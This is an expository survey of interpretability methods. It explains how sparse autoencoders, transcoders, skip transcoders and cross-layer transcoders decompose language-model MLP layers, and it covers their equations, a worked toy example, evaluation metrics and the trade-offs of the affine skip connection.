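# Transcoders and Skip Transcoders Compared with Sparse Autoencoders on Practical Tasks

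## Background: MLP layers, features and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model to break that activity into readable parts. It rewrites a vector of several thousand numbers as a weighted sum of perhaps fifty directions, chosen from a list of many thousands. A transcoder has almost the same design, but it predicts the output of one of the model's layers from that layer's input. Both tools come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to describe a neural network's computation in terms a person can follow. The list of directions that either tool learns is called a dictionary, and each entry is called a feature (or, in some papers, a "latent").

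In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) advised researchers to switch from one common kind of SAE to transcoders, largely because language models could explain transcoder features more accurately. To judge that advice, readers need to know something about the layer that both tools describe.

### The residual stream and the MLP layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called an embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, also called a feed-forward layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as reading from the vector through a linear map and adding its result back to the vector. The running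 total at each token position is called the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token embedding plus the output of every layer so far. Attention layers move information between token positions, while MLP layers work on each position separately.

Inside the MLP layer sit the neurons. For an input vector $x$, the layer computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\, v_i + b, \qquad a_i(x) = \phi(k_i \cdot x + c_i).$$

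Each neuron $i$ has an input direction $k_i$. The dot product of $x$ and $k_i$ measures how far $x$ points in that direction, and the nonlinear function $\phi$ turns the result into an activation $a_i$. The neuron then adds its output direction $v_i$, scaled by $a_i$, to the layer's output. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) uses this form of the equation, which goes back to Geva and colleagues (2021). This form makes it easy to see that the layer's output is always a weighted sum of the same fixed vectors, and that only the weights change from token to token.

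An MLP layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Google's Gemma 2 2B, a small open model that many of these experiments use, has a 2,304-dimensional residual stream and 9,216 neurons in each of its 26 MLP layers.

Most recent open models have gated MLP layers. Each neuron in these layers has two input directions, and its activation is a product of two terms, so it can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) shows that at large activations a gated neuron still responds to roughly one direction per sign. That direction is the sum of the two input vectors for one sign and their difference for the other.

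### Why single neurons are hard to read

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they fire on unrelated kinds of text. Collecting the text on which a neuron fires therefore often reveals no common theme. For example, Shabalin and Piotrowski studied a prompt on which Gemma 3 4B has to translate the Russian word for "red". In layer 22 they found no neuron for redness. Three neurons fired instead, and each also fires on unrelated material.

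The usual explanation is superposition. According to *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them. This works because only a few concepts are in use on any given token. A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. When only a few of those are in use at once, they interfere with each other very little.

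The residual stream is even more crowded. Elhage and colleagues calculate that the neurons in the layers before the midpoint of a 50-layer model outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one, and all of them write into it. The stream's individual coordinates are also arbitrary, since one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weight matrices to match without changing the model's behaviour, so there is little point in reading them one at a time.

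### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is roughly right, then an activation vector is a sum of a few concept directions from a long list that nobody has written down. An SAE is an attempt to recover the list. In the terms of *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it treats activations as mixtures of unknown basis elements and solves for the basis. An encoder computes feature activations $f$ from the vector $x$, and a decoder turns them back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

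$$f = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

Each row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is one feature's encoder direction, and the matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is its decoder direction. The vector $f$ is much longer than $x$: public dictionaries run from about 16,000 features to a million. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f),$$

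where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and $S$ penalises the use of many features at once. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two aims, which pull against each other. For a given training method and dictionary size, fewer active features generally mean a worse reconstruction.

Early SAEs used the ReLU function for $\sigma$, which sets negative values to zero, and took $S$ to be the sum of the activations. This sum penalizes the size of the activations as well as their number, so training shrinks all of them and the reconstruction becomes less accurate. Two later designs avoid this problem, and most dictionaries in the transcoder literature use one of them.

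*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) introduced the TopK design for language models. For each token, the encoder keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty.

The JumpReLU design, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gives every feature its own learned threshold $\theta$:

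$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A feature's value before the activation function is often slightly above zero even when its concept is absent, and a plain ReLU lets these false positives through. Lowering the bias would remove them, but it would also reduce every genuine activation by the same amount. A threshold removes them without changing the genuine activations. The penalty here is the number of active features. That count doesn't change smoothly as a threshold moves, so it provides no gradient for ordinary training, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate one from the values close to the threshold.

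Suppose four features have values of 3.0, 0.9, 0.2 and −1.0 on some token. ReLU keeps the first three. TopK with $k=2$ keeps the first two, and so does JumpReLU if every threshold is 0.5. If the values on another token are 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and −1.0, TopK still keeps two features, but JumpReLU keeps none. TopK therefore fixes the number of active features on every token, while JumpReLU controls only the average. On Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK SAEs with the same average number of active features, and that features from the two were about equally interpretable. Comparing a JumpReLU dictionary with a TopK one therefore still has some value, though comparing two dictionaries with the same activation function is cleaner.

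### Where the autoencoder sits

An SAE can reconstruct any vector in the model, and the term "SAE" alone doesn't specify which one. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), an open release of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, includes SAEs trained at three sites in every layer. One site, the output of the attention heads, plays little part in comparisons with transcoders, but the other two are important to them.

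An MLP-output SAE reconstructs the vector that a single MLP layer adds to the residual stream. A residual-stream SAE reconstructs the stream itself, including what all the layers so far have added. The MLP-output SAE is closely related to a transcoder because both have the same target, the MLP layer's output, but the SAE's encoder receives that output while the transcoder's encoder receives the layer's input. Paulo and colleagues used MLP-output SAEs for their comparison, and their main advice concerns those.

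A residual-stream SAE reconstructs a different target from a transcoder, so their reconstruction errors are not directly comparable. It also has access to concepts that earlier layers wrote into the stream and that the current MLP layer may not use, which could help with tasks such as text classification. However, Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs on neighbouring points of the residual stream learned very similar features, while SAEs on neighbouring MLP layers learned different ones.

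### Measuring what a dictionary loses

L0, the average number of features active on a token, measures sparsity. Reconstruction error means little without L0, because almost any dictionary reconstructs well if enough of its features are active.

The standard measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU. It divides the dictionary's squared error by the squared error of a baseline that always predicts the average vector. For example, a layer might output a single number, with values of 2, 4, 6 and 8 on four tokens. The average is 5, and always predicting 5 gives squared errors of 9, 1, 1 and 9, which add up to 20. If a dictionary outputs 3, 4, 6 and 7, its squared errors add up to 2, so its FVU is 2/20, or 0.1. A perfect dictionary scores 0, one that does no better than the baseline scores 1, and one that does worse scores above 1. In tests by Ye and colleagues,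 a public SAE on the MLP output of layer 13 in Gemma 2 2B explained about 70 percent of the variance, an FVU of roughly 0.3.

FVU depends only on the size of the errors, not on how much they affect the rest of the model. To measure that effect, researchers replace the real activation with the reconstruction as the model runs and record the loss increase, which is the rise in next-token cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is the average negative log probability that the model gave to the actual next token. McDougall and colleagues found consistently larger loss increases for residual-stream SAEs than for MLP-output SAEs, although FVU was roughly the same at both sites. This is probably because an error in the residual stream damages everything the model has computed so far, while an error in one MLP output damages only one of the terms that add up to the stream.

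Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's entire set of predictions before and after the splice:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_j p_j \log \frac{p_j}{q_j},$$

with $p$ the original probabilities and $q$ the new ones. It can detect damage that the loss misses. If the original model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the spliced model gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, then the loss is unchanged whenever the first token is the correct one. The KL divergence is about 0.42, because the model's second choice has changed.

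Some papers convert the loss increase into a percentage "recovered", which can be misleading. Gao and colleagues spliced an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4's residual stream and recovered 98.2 percent of the loss, where zero percent means wiping out the stream. Wiping out the stream does so much damage that nearly any replacement scores well on this scale. With the SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

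### The layer's own neurons as a baseline

The equations for the MLP layer and an SAE's decoder both describe a sum of fixed vectors with varying weights. An MLP layer is thus already a dictionary with input and output directions. It mainly lacks strict sparsity, which one can impose by setting all but the most active neurons to zero. Here, "neurons" means the activations $a_i$ inside the layer, not the coordinates of its output vector.

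Research groups build this baseline differently. Ameisen and colleagues set every neuron below a chosen cut-off to zero, having observed that neurons are easier to interpret at higher activations. Ye and colleagues keep the top $k$ neurons, with $k = 10$ in their main experiments. Shabalin and Piotrowski keep around 50 and count each gated neuron as two features, one for each sign. By that count, an MLP layer in Gemma 2 2B has 18,432 features without additional training, slightly more than the 16,384 in the transcoder that Ye and colleagues tested on the same model.

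Thresholding has its own drawback, since the ten most active neurons in layer 13 of that model explained only 16 percent of the variance in the layer's output. Researchers also disagree about how close neurons come to trained dictionaries on other measures. But neurons are worth including in any comparison because they are parts of the model's real computation. A trained dictionary can yield plausible features that owe little to what the model has learned. Ye and colleagues point to earlier work in which SAEs found interpretable features even in transformers with random weights. If a trained dictionary can't beat neurons at a task, there seems to be little reason to train one for it.

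A good score for reconstruction and sparsity also does not show that a dictionary is useful. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per token could reconstruct every vector perfectly by giving each its own entry, but would be of no interest. Readable features are a better sign, but a dictionary can have them, reconstruct well, and still not help anyone classify text, change a model's behaviour or predict the effect of an edit. The practical question is whether transcoders' more readable features make them more useful for these tasks than SAEs and the layer's own neurons.

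## How a transcoder imitates an MLP layer

To train a transcoder, researchers run the original model over a large body of text and record, for every token, the vector $x$ that enters a particular MLP layer and the vector $y = \mathrm{MLP}(x)$ that the layer adds to the residual stream. The transcoder learns to predict $y$ from $x$, while the original model's weights stay fixed.

From there it works like an SAE. The encoder turns $x$ into a few active features, and the decoder adds up their decoder directions, each scaled by its activation, to give the prediction. Here are the formulas beside those of an MLP-output SAE:

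| | MLP-output SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | $f = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,y + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$ | $f = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$ |
| Output | $\hat{y} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ | $\hat{y} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ |
| Loss | $\lVert y - \hat{y}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,S(f)$ | $\lVert y - \hat{y}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,S(f)$ |

The only difference is that the SAE's encoder reads $y$ and the transcoder's reads $x$. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) instead describes a difference in training objective, starting from an autoencoder that reads $x$ and rebuilds $x$, then changing the target to $y$. Its transcoders use ReLU and are trained with a penalty on the sum of the activations, while Paulo and colleagues use TopK and no penalty. They also start training with the decoder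 weights at zero and $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ at the layer's average output, so an untrained transcoder predicts the average for every token and has an FVU of 1.

The exact point at which a transcoder reads $x$ varies slightly. Most models rescale the residual stream just before each MLP layer, and the transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) read $x$ after this rescaling. In most models, $x$ also includes the output of the attention layer in the same block. The Pythia models, used in many transcoder experiments, are an exception because their attention and MLP layers run in parallel.

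A transcoder has the same form as the layer it imitates, with features in place of neurons, but it is much wider and sparser. For Gemma 2 2B, Paulo and colleagues trained dictionaries with 131,072 features, about 14 times the number of neurons in the layer, and allowed only 32 of them to be active on each token. A transcoder can take the layer's place when the model runs, but an SAE can't, because the layer has to run first to produce the SAE's input.

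### A layer small enough to compute by hand

Consider a made-up layer with two input coordinates. The first is positive if the token is a Polish surname and negative if it is an English one. The second measures how clearly the text belongs to an academic citation. The output has two coordinates as well: the first marks the token as a surname, and the second predicts that a year will follow. Three ReLU neurons connect them:

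$$a_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad a_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + x_2), \quad a_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2),$$

$$y = a_1\,(1, 0) + a_2\,(1, 0) + a_3\,(-2, 2).$$

Neurons 1 and 2 are polysemantic. Each fires on one kind of surname and also on citations.

An SAE trained on the output of this layer needs only two features. A "surname" feature has (1, 0) as both its encoder and its decoder direction, and a "year ahead" feature has (0, 1) as both. A transcoder can manage with three:

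| Transcoder feature | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Polish surname | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| English surname | (−1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Citation | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |

Here is what the layer and the two dictionaries do on four tokens, assuming that both dictionaries use ReLU and have no biases:

| Token | $x$ | Neurons | $y$ | Active SAE features | Active transcoder features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
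| Polish surname | (3, 0) | 3, 0, 0 | (3, 0) | surname 3 | Polish surname 3 |
| English surname | (−3, 0) | 0, 3, 0 | (3, 0) | surname 3 | English surname 3 |
| Word in a citation | (0, 2) | 2, 2, 2 | (0, 4) | year ahead 4 | citation 2 |
| Polish surname in a citation | (3, 1) | 4, 0, 1 | (2, 2) | surname 2, year ahead 2 | Polish surname 2, citation 1 |

On the last token, the layer computes 4 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−2, 2) = (2, 2). The SAE takes this output and reconstructs it as 2 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1). The transcoder takes the layer's input, (3, 1). Its Polish surname feature gets 3 − 1 = 2, and its citation feature gets 1. Its English surname feature gets −3 − 1 = −4, which ReLU sets to zero. The transcoder's prediction is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 2) = (2, 2), the same as the layer's output.

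Both dictionaries reproduce the MLP's output exactly on all four tokens. The SAE's features activate identically on the Polish and the English surname, as they would in any SAE on this output, because the encoder receives the same vector for both. But the transcoder needs two features here, because a single ReLU feature without a bias can't fire on both (3, 0) and (−3, 0).

The transcoder could also have reproduced the MLP layer's output exactly by copying the three neurons. But the copy would use seven activations over the four tokens, while the transcoder's own features use five, so a penalty on the number of active features favours those features.

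### Trigger and effect

Each transcoder feature has an encoder direction, which determines what in the layer's input makes the feature fire, and a decoder direction, which determines what the feature adds to the output. In the toy layer, the Polish surname feature has encoder direction (1, −1), so a citation weakens it. Its decoder direction is (1, 0), so the feature marks surnames in general.

An SAE feature's encoder and decoder directions are both in the MLP layer's output space. The toy SAE's surname feature fires when the layer's output contains the surname marker, and it adds the same marker to the reconstruction. To find which inputs produce the marker, one would have to work back through the layer's neurons.

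Researchers can sometimes tell what activates a transcoder feature from the weights alone, without running the model on any text. The residual stream begins as the token's embedding, so the dot product of a feature's encoder direction with each embedding in the vocabulary shows how strongly each token would directly contribute to the feature's activation. Dunefsky and colleagues call this list of scores a de-embedding. For one feature in the first MLP layer of GPT2-small, the highest scores went to word fragments such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature apparently responds to surnames, mostly Polish ones.

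The same paper gives an example of features whose trigger and effect differ. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT2-small should continue with a number above 37. In a late MLP layer, Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoder features that fire when the starting year falls in a certain range. Their outputs make later years more likely as the next token. Someone who knew only the trigger would probably call them "year" features and miss that they help the model compare years.

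This matters for the way researchers name features. They usually look at the text on which a feature fires, which depends only on the encoder. When Dunefsky and colleagues rated features by hand, they therefore compared the transcoder with an SAE trained on the layer's input, so that both encoders worked in the same space. Labels can also confuse a feature's input with its output. Ameisen and colleagues, studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers, at first labelled one feature as standing for sums that end in 5, because the text that came after the point where it fired misled them. The feature fires when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

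Because a transcoder feature has both an encoder and a decoder direction, one can also compare it with the layer's neurons on both the input and output sides. Shabalin and Piotrowski try to express both directions of each feature using the same four neurons. An MLP-output SAE would allow this comparison only on the output side.

### Predicting a vector and compressing one

An SAE's encoder receives the same vector that the SAE has to produce, so the task is to describe that vector with few features. Paulo and colleagues call this compression and contrast it with modelling what the layer does. A transcoder's encoder receives the layer's input $x$ but not its output $y$, so it has to carry out some version of the layer's computation to produce suitable activations.

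Reading $x$ instead of $y$ could make a transcoder's reconstruction worse or better than an SAE's, and it isn't obvious in advance which effect is larger. It could be worse because the encoder has only one linear map and one activation function with which to replace thousands of neurons, and any mistake there adds to the error. It could be better because the layer computes $y$ from $x$ alone, so $x$ contains all the information in $y$ and usually more. The layer has more neurons than its output has dimensions, so many different combinations of active neurons can produce nearly the same output. An SAE would have trouble telling these combinations apart, while a transcoder reads the vector from which every neuron computes its activation.

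*DifFRACT* (2026) compares SAEs and transcoders with identical architectures and training setups on FLUX.1 [schnell], an image generator rather than a language model. The comparison covers three depths of the model, for both its image stream and its text stream. In all six cases, the transcoders' error at a given L0 was about the same as the SAEs' or modestly lower. The transcoders' harder task didn't reduce their accuracy, at least in this model.

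A transcoder can also predict the right outputs on its training text while computing a different function from the layer's. Suppose the toy layer's training text never had a negative second coordinate, and then a token arrives with $x = (3, -1)$. Only the layer's first neuron fires, with activation 2, so the layer outputs (2, 0). The transcoder's Polish surname feature gets 3 + 1 = 4, so the transcoder predicts (4, 0), even though it had no error on the four earlier tokens. Ameisen and colleagues warn that in real models, too, a transcoder that fit the training text perfectly could still make large errors on unfamiliar inputs.

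The toy SAE handles this token correctly because the real layer has already computed (2, 0), and the SAE only has to reconstruct it. SAEs can also fail on unfamiliar vectors, but they can't misrepresent how the layer turns its input into its output because they don't model that step.

### Where the idea came from

The first version of the transcoder was a side experiment. In *Some open source dictionaries and dictionary learning*, Marks and Mueller (2023) released a set of SAEs and their training code, which included an option called "MLP stretchers", suggested by Max Li. Features might correspond to the neurons of a sufficiently large model, so one could train a wider, sparser version of an MLP layer and look at its neurons. In their example, a layer with 1,024 neurons gets a dictionary of 16,384 features. The results "seemed decent", but they didn't take the idea further.

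Shortly afterwards, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) included a short note by Templeton and three colleagues, "Predicting Future Activations", about three SAE variants they were trying. The first predicted the neurons' activations from their values just before the nonlinear function, the second predicted the MLP layer's output from the residual stream before it, and the third did the same for an attention layer. Researchers now call the second a transcoder. Templeton and colleagues found interpretable features with both MLP variants but couldn't say whether they were better or worse than those of ordinary SAEs. They stressed that circuit analysis, which traces how earlier features cause later ones, becomes much easier when a dictionary reads from and writes to the residual stream.

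Dunefsky and colleagues then carried out the first full evaluation, on GPT2-small and on Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They too wanted transcoders mainly for circuit analysis. They set out to check that transcoders were no worse than SAEs on sparsity, accuracy and readability, and concluded that they were at least as good. The following year, Paulo and colleagues made the stronger claim that transcoder features are considerably easier to interpret than SAE features.

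### Cross-layer transcoders

A plain transcoder covers one MLP layer. To describe a whole model, researchers train one for each layer, and the same concept may then appear repeatedly. Ameisen and colleagues saw this with per-layer transcoders when they gave a model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". One path of length seven consisted entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next.

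A cross-layer transcoder is meant to merge such repeats. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. In the version of Ameisen and colleagues, the activations at layer $\ell$ and the predicted output of that layer are

$$f^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, f^{\ell'}.$$

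A feature thus has one encoder direction but a separate decoder direction for each layer it writes to. All the layers train together, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_i \tanh\left(c\,\lVert w_i^{\ell} \rVert\, f_i^{\ell}\right),$$

where $w_i^{\ell}$ is all of a feature's decoder directions joined into one long vector, and $c$ is a constant that the researchers choose. The tanh function climbs from 0 towards 1 and then levels off, so an active feature costs at most $\lambda$ however many layers it writes to. Five strongly active copies of a concept in five layers would cost nearly $5\lambda$. The penalty therefore rewards merging them.

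Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) reported the first preliminary experiments with this design in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. One reason they gave for wanting dictionaries that span several layers is that a concept can stay in the residual stream across many layers. Suppose two features are present at five successive layers, and the model combines them into a third that is present at the last three. Separate residual-stream SAEs for each layer would contain 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features in total, while an ideal cross-layer dictionary would contain three.

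The other reason is that a model may split a single step of computation between neighbouring layers. Each layer adds its output to the same residual stream, so two layers can compute one feature almost in parallel. A dictionary for either layer alone would then capture only part of that feature.

Merging shortens the explanations. For the capital-city analogy, Ameisen and colleagues report that the average path from the prompt to the answer has 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer one. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the Copenhagen chain to features in layer 1. The shorter path may omit steps that the original model takes, and Lindsey and colleagues had already warned that the causal explanation would probably differ from the model's actual computation.

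Cross-layer transcoders also take a lot of memory and compute to train. Each layer needs a separate decoder matrix for itself and for every later layer, so a 16-layer model needs 136 decoder matrices instead of 16. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder on Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 features per layer. Its decoders alone contain about 18 billion weights, while the model itself has little more than 1 billion parameters. Sixteen plain transcoders of the same width would have about 2 billion decoder weights. Training used 300 million tokens of text and took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs.

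Most direct comparisons with SAEs use transcoders that cover a single layer. Some of these add a skip connection, which takes much less compute and carries the layer's input straight to the output through an affine map.

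## What the affine skip connection adds

Paulo and colleagues call a transcoder with this extra path a skip transcoder. It predicts the layer's output as

$$\hat{y} = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\mathrm{skip}}\,x + b_2.$$

Here $W_1$ and $b_1$ form the encoder and $W_2$ is the decoder, so without the $W_{\mathrm{skip}}$ term this is a plain TopK transcoder. The skip matrix multiplies the whole input and adds the result to the output on every token. Together with $b_2$, it forms an affine map (a linear map plus a constant). The skip term doesn't count towards L0, because TopK limits only the features.

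As with a plain transcoder, training starts with $W_2$ at zero and $b_2$ at the layer's average output. $W_{\mathrm{skip}}$ also starts at zero. The encoder doesn't change on the first training step because it affects the output only through the decoder, which is still zero. The decoder and the skip matrix both start fitting the layer on that step, and the loss doesn't require the skip matrix to learn the linear part. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) used the same recipe on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia 160M, with 32 active features and 8 billion tokens of text. It reports a better approximation of the layer with no loss in interpretability scores, and leaves a deeper analysis of the skip to future work.

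### The rank argument

The theoretical case for a skip connection rests on how a layer responds to small changes in its input. If $x$ changes by a small vector $\delta$, the output changes by roughly $J\delta$, where $J$ is the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives $J_{ij} = \partial y_i / \partial x_j$. So the layer behaves like a linear map near any one token's input, but the map differs between tokens because different neurons are active.

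Differentiating the equation for an ungated MLP layer gives

$$J_{\mathrm{MLP}}(x) = \sum_i \phi'(k_i \cdot x + c_i)\; v_i\, k_i^{\top}.$$

Each term is a matrix that moves the output along $v_i$ in proportion to the change's component along a neuron's input direction $k_i$. Its rank, the number of independent directions in which it can move the output, is 1. The sum of $n$ such terms has rank at most $n$.

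In a plain transcoder only the active features contribute, because a small change leaves the others at zero. If $A(x)$ is the set of active features, with encoder directions $e_i$ and decoder directions $d_i$, then

$$J_{\mathrm{TC}}(x) = \sum_{i \in A(x)} d_i\, e_i^{\top}.$$

With $k$ active features, the rank is at most $k$.

The toy layer shows the two sums side by side. On the Polish surname in a citation, neurons 1 and 3 are active, and so are the Polish surname and citation features:

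$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&-2\\0&2\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{neurons}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&2\end{pmatrix} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{features}}.$$

The Jacobians are equal, so the transcoder responds to small changes exactly as the layer does. But the matrix has rank 2, so a transcoder limited to one active feature couldn't match it.

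In Gemma 2 2B the gap is much larger. The layer's input and output each have 2,304 dimensions, and the transcoders of Paulo and colleagues have 32 active features, so their Jacobians have rank 32 at most. Small changes to the input in at least 2,272 independent directions therefore have no effect on the transcoder's output. The MLP layer has 9,216 neurons, and its smooth activation function rarely has a slope of exactly zero, so nearly every neuron contributes a term to its Jacobian and the rank can reach 2,304. This is also true with gating, because in Shabalin and Piotrowski's formula for a gated layer, each neuron still adds one rank-1 term, with an input direction that is a token-dependent mixture of its two input vectors.

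A skip connection adds $W_{\mathrm{skip}}$, a 2,304 × 2,304 matrix that can have full rank, to the transcoder's Jacobian. It adds the same matrix on every token, so subtracting the Jacobians at two different tokens cancels $W_{\mathrm{skip}}$ and leaves at most $2k = 64$ rank-1 terms. The skip can therefore reproduce a high-rank response that all tokens share, but only the features can make the response differ between tokens.

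How much the rank limit hurts depends on the layer. Any Jacobian can be broken down into independent directions with strengths $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$, called singular values. Shabalin and Piotrowski use these to compute the highest cosine similarity that any matrix of rank $k$ could have with the layer's Jacobian:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i \leq k} \sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}}.$$

If all 2,304 strengths were equal, the ceiling for rank 32 would be about 0.12. If the first 32 accounted for 90 percent of the sum of squares, it would be 0.95. The results on Gemma 3 models suggest that rank isn't the main problem. Thresholded neurons have the same rank limit as a plain transcoder with the same number of active features, yet in late layers their similarity to the layer's Jacobian was 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder's, and they got most of the way to the ceiling. A plain transcoder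 could apparently do much better without more rank.

*Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, gets around the limit more flexibly by replacing each feature with a small linear map that switches on only for certain inputs. These maps have ranks between 32 and 512, so a few active ones can give a Jacobian of much higher rank than L0. The high-rank part can also vary from token to token, which a single skip matrix doesn't allow. On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest of these mixtures had lower error at a given L0 than transcoders trained with 1,024 times the compute. However, one active map of rank 512 does far more than one active feature, so equal L0 doesn't mean equally simple explanations. The same problem applies to the skip connection, because L0 doesn't count its matrix.

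### What it costs and what it gains

For Gemma 2 2B, the skip matrix has 2,304² weights, or about 5.3 million. A transcoder with 131,072 features has about 604 million parameters in its encoder and decoder, so the skip adds 0.88 percent. The same number of weights would be enough for 1,152 more features.

For a residual stream of width $d$ and a dictionary of $M$ features, the skip increases the transcoder's parameter count by a fraction of about $d/(2M)$. This is not always negligible. Gemma 3 27B has a stream width of 5,376, so adding a skip to a transcoder with 16,384 features makes it 16 percent larger.

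Gemma Scope 2, which Google released in December 2025, provides the widest set of matched transcoders with and without an affine skip. McDougall and colleagues trained both versions for every MLP layer of Gemma 3 in five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They used widths of roughly 16,000 and 256,000 features and target L0 values of 10 and 100, and covered more combinations at four selected layers of each model. For the two smallest models, they also trained cross-layer transcoders with and without skips. Each of these skips runs only from a layer's input to the same layer's output.

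At a given L0, both single-layer and cross-layer transcoders had lower FVU with skips than without. The team called the skips "strictly beneficial" and recommended the skip versions for circuit analysis.

McDougall and colleagues give two reasons for the gain. A skip adds trainable parameters, and it models the linear part of the layer without using up features. The extra parameters can't explain much of the gain in wide dictionaries. In Gemma 3 1B, for instance, a skip adds only about 0.2 percent to the parameter count of a transcoder with 262,144 features. McDougall and colleagues also hoped that skips would help with concepts that the model spreads over several layers. If a layer only rotates a concept that an earlier layer wrote, the skip can model the rotation, and the decoder can be used mainly for what is new.

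### How much the affine map explains by itself

Counting lower FVU as progress is problematic because nobody has interpreted the skip matrix. The matrix is dense, so every input coordinate can affect every output coordinate, and it has no separate units that activate on a recognisable kind of text. A list of active features shows none of what the matrix does.

This happens even in the toy layer. Its second output coordinate, which predicts that a year will follow, equals $2x_2$ on all four of the original tokens. A skip matrix can compute that directly:

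$$W_{\mathrm{skip}} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The transcoder no longer needs its citation feature to reproduce the layer's output exactly, and the number of feature activations over the four tokens falls from five to three. This is an improvement by the standard measures. But no feature is active on the word in a citation, although the layer writes (0, 4) there, so a reader looking at the features would learn nothing about why the model expects a year.

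The skip connection is also active on every input. For the unfamiliar input (3, −1), the correct output is (2, 0), but the plain transcoder predicts (4, 0). The skip transcoder is further off and predicts (4, −2), because its matrix extends the pattern into a region where the real neurons stop firing.

Measuring what the features contribute requires knowing the error of the best affine map without features. Suppose that on some layer this map has an FVU of 0.30, a plain transcoder 0.20, and a skip transcoder 0.15. The skip transcoder is the most accurate, but its features reduce the FVU by only 0.15 beyond the affine map, while the plain transcoder's features explain 0.80 of the variance. Because features can also capture part of the linear relationship, there is no unique way to divide the explained variance between them and the skip connection, but the skip transcoder's FVU alone gives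 no information about the split.

Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, measured this for every MLP layer of three small models, using exact least squares. The share of variance that an affine map explains varies enormously, even between neighbouring layers:

| Model | Least linear layer | Most linear layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.22 (ninth) | 0.996 (third) |
| Pythia 160M | 0.45 (second) | 0.99 (twelfth) |
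| llama-160m | 0.37 (sixth) | 0.98 (fourth) |

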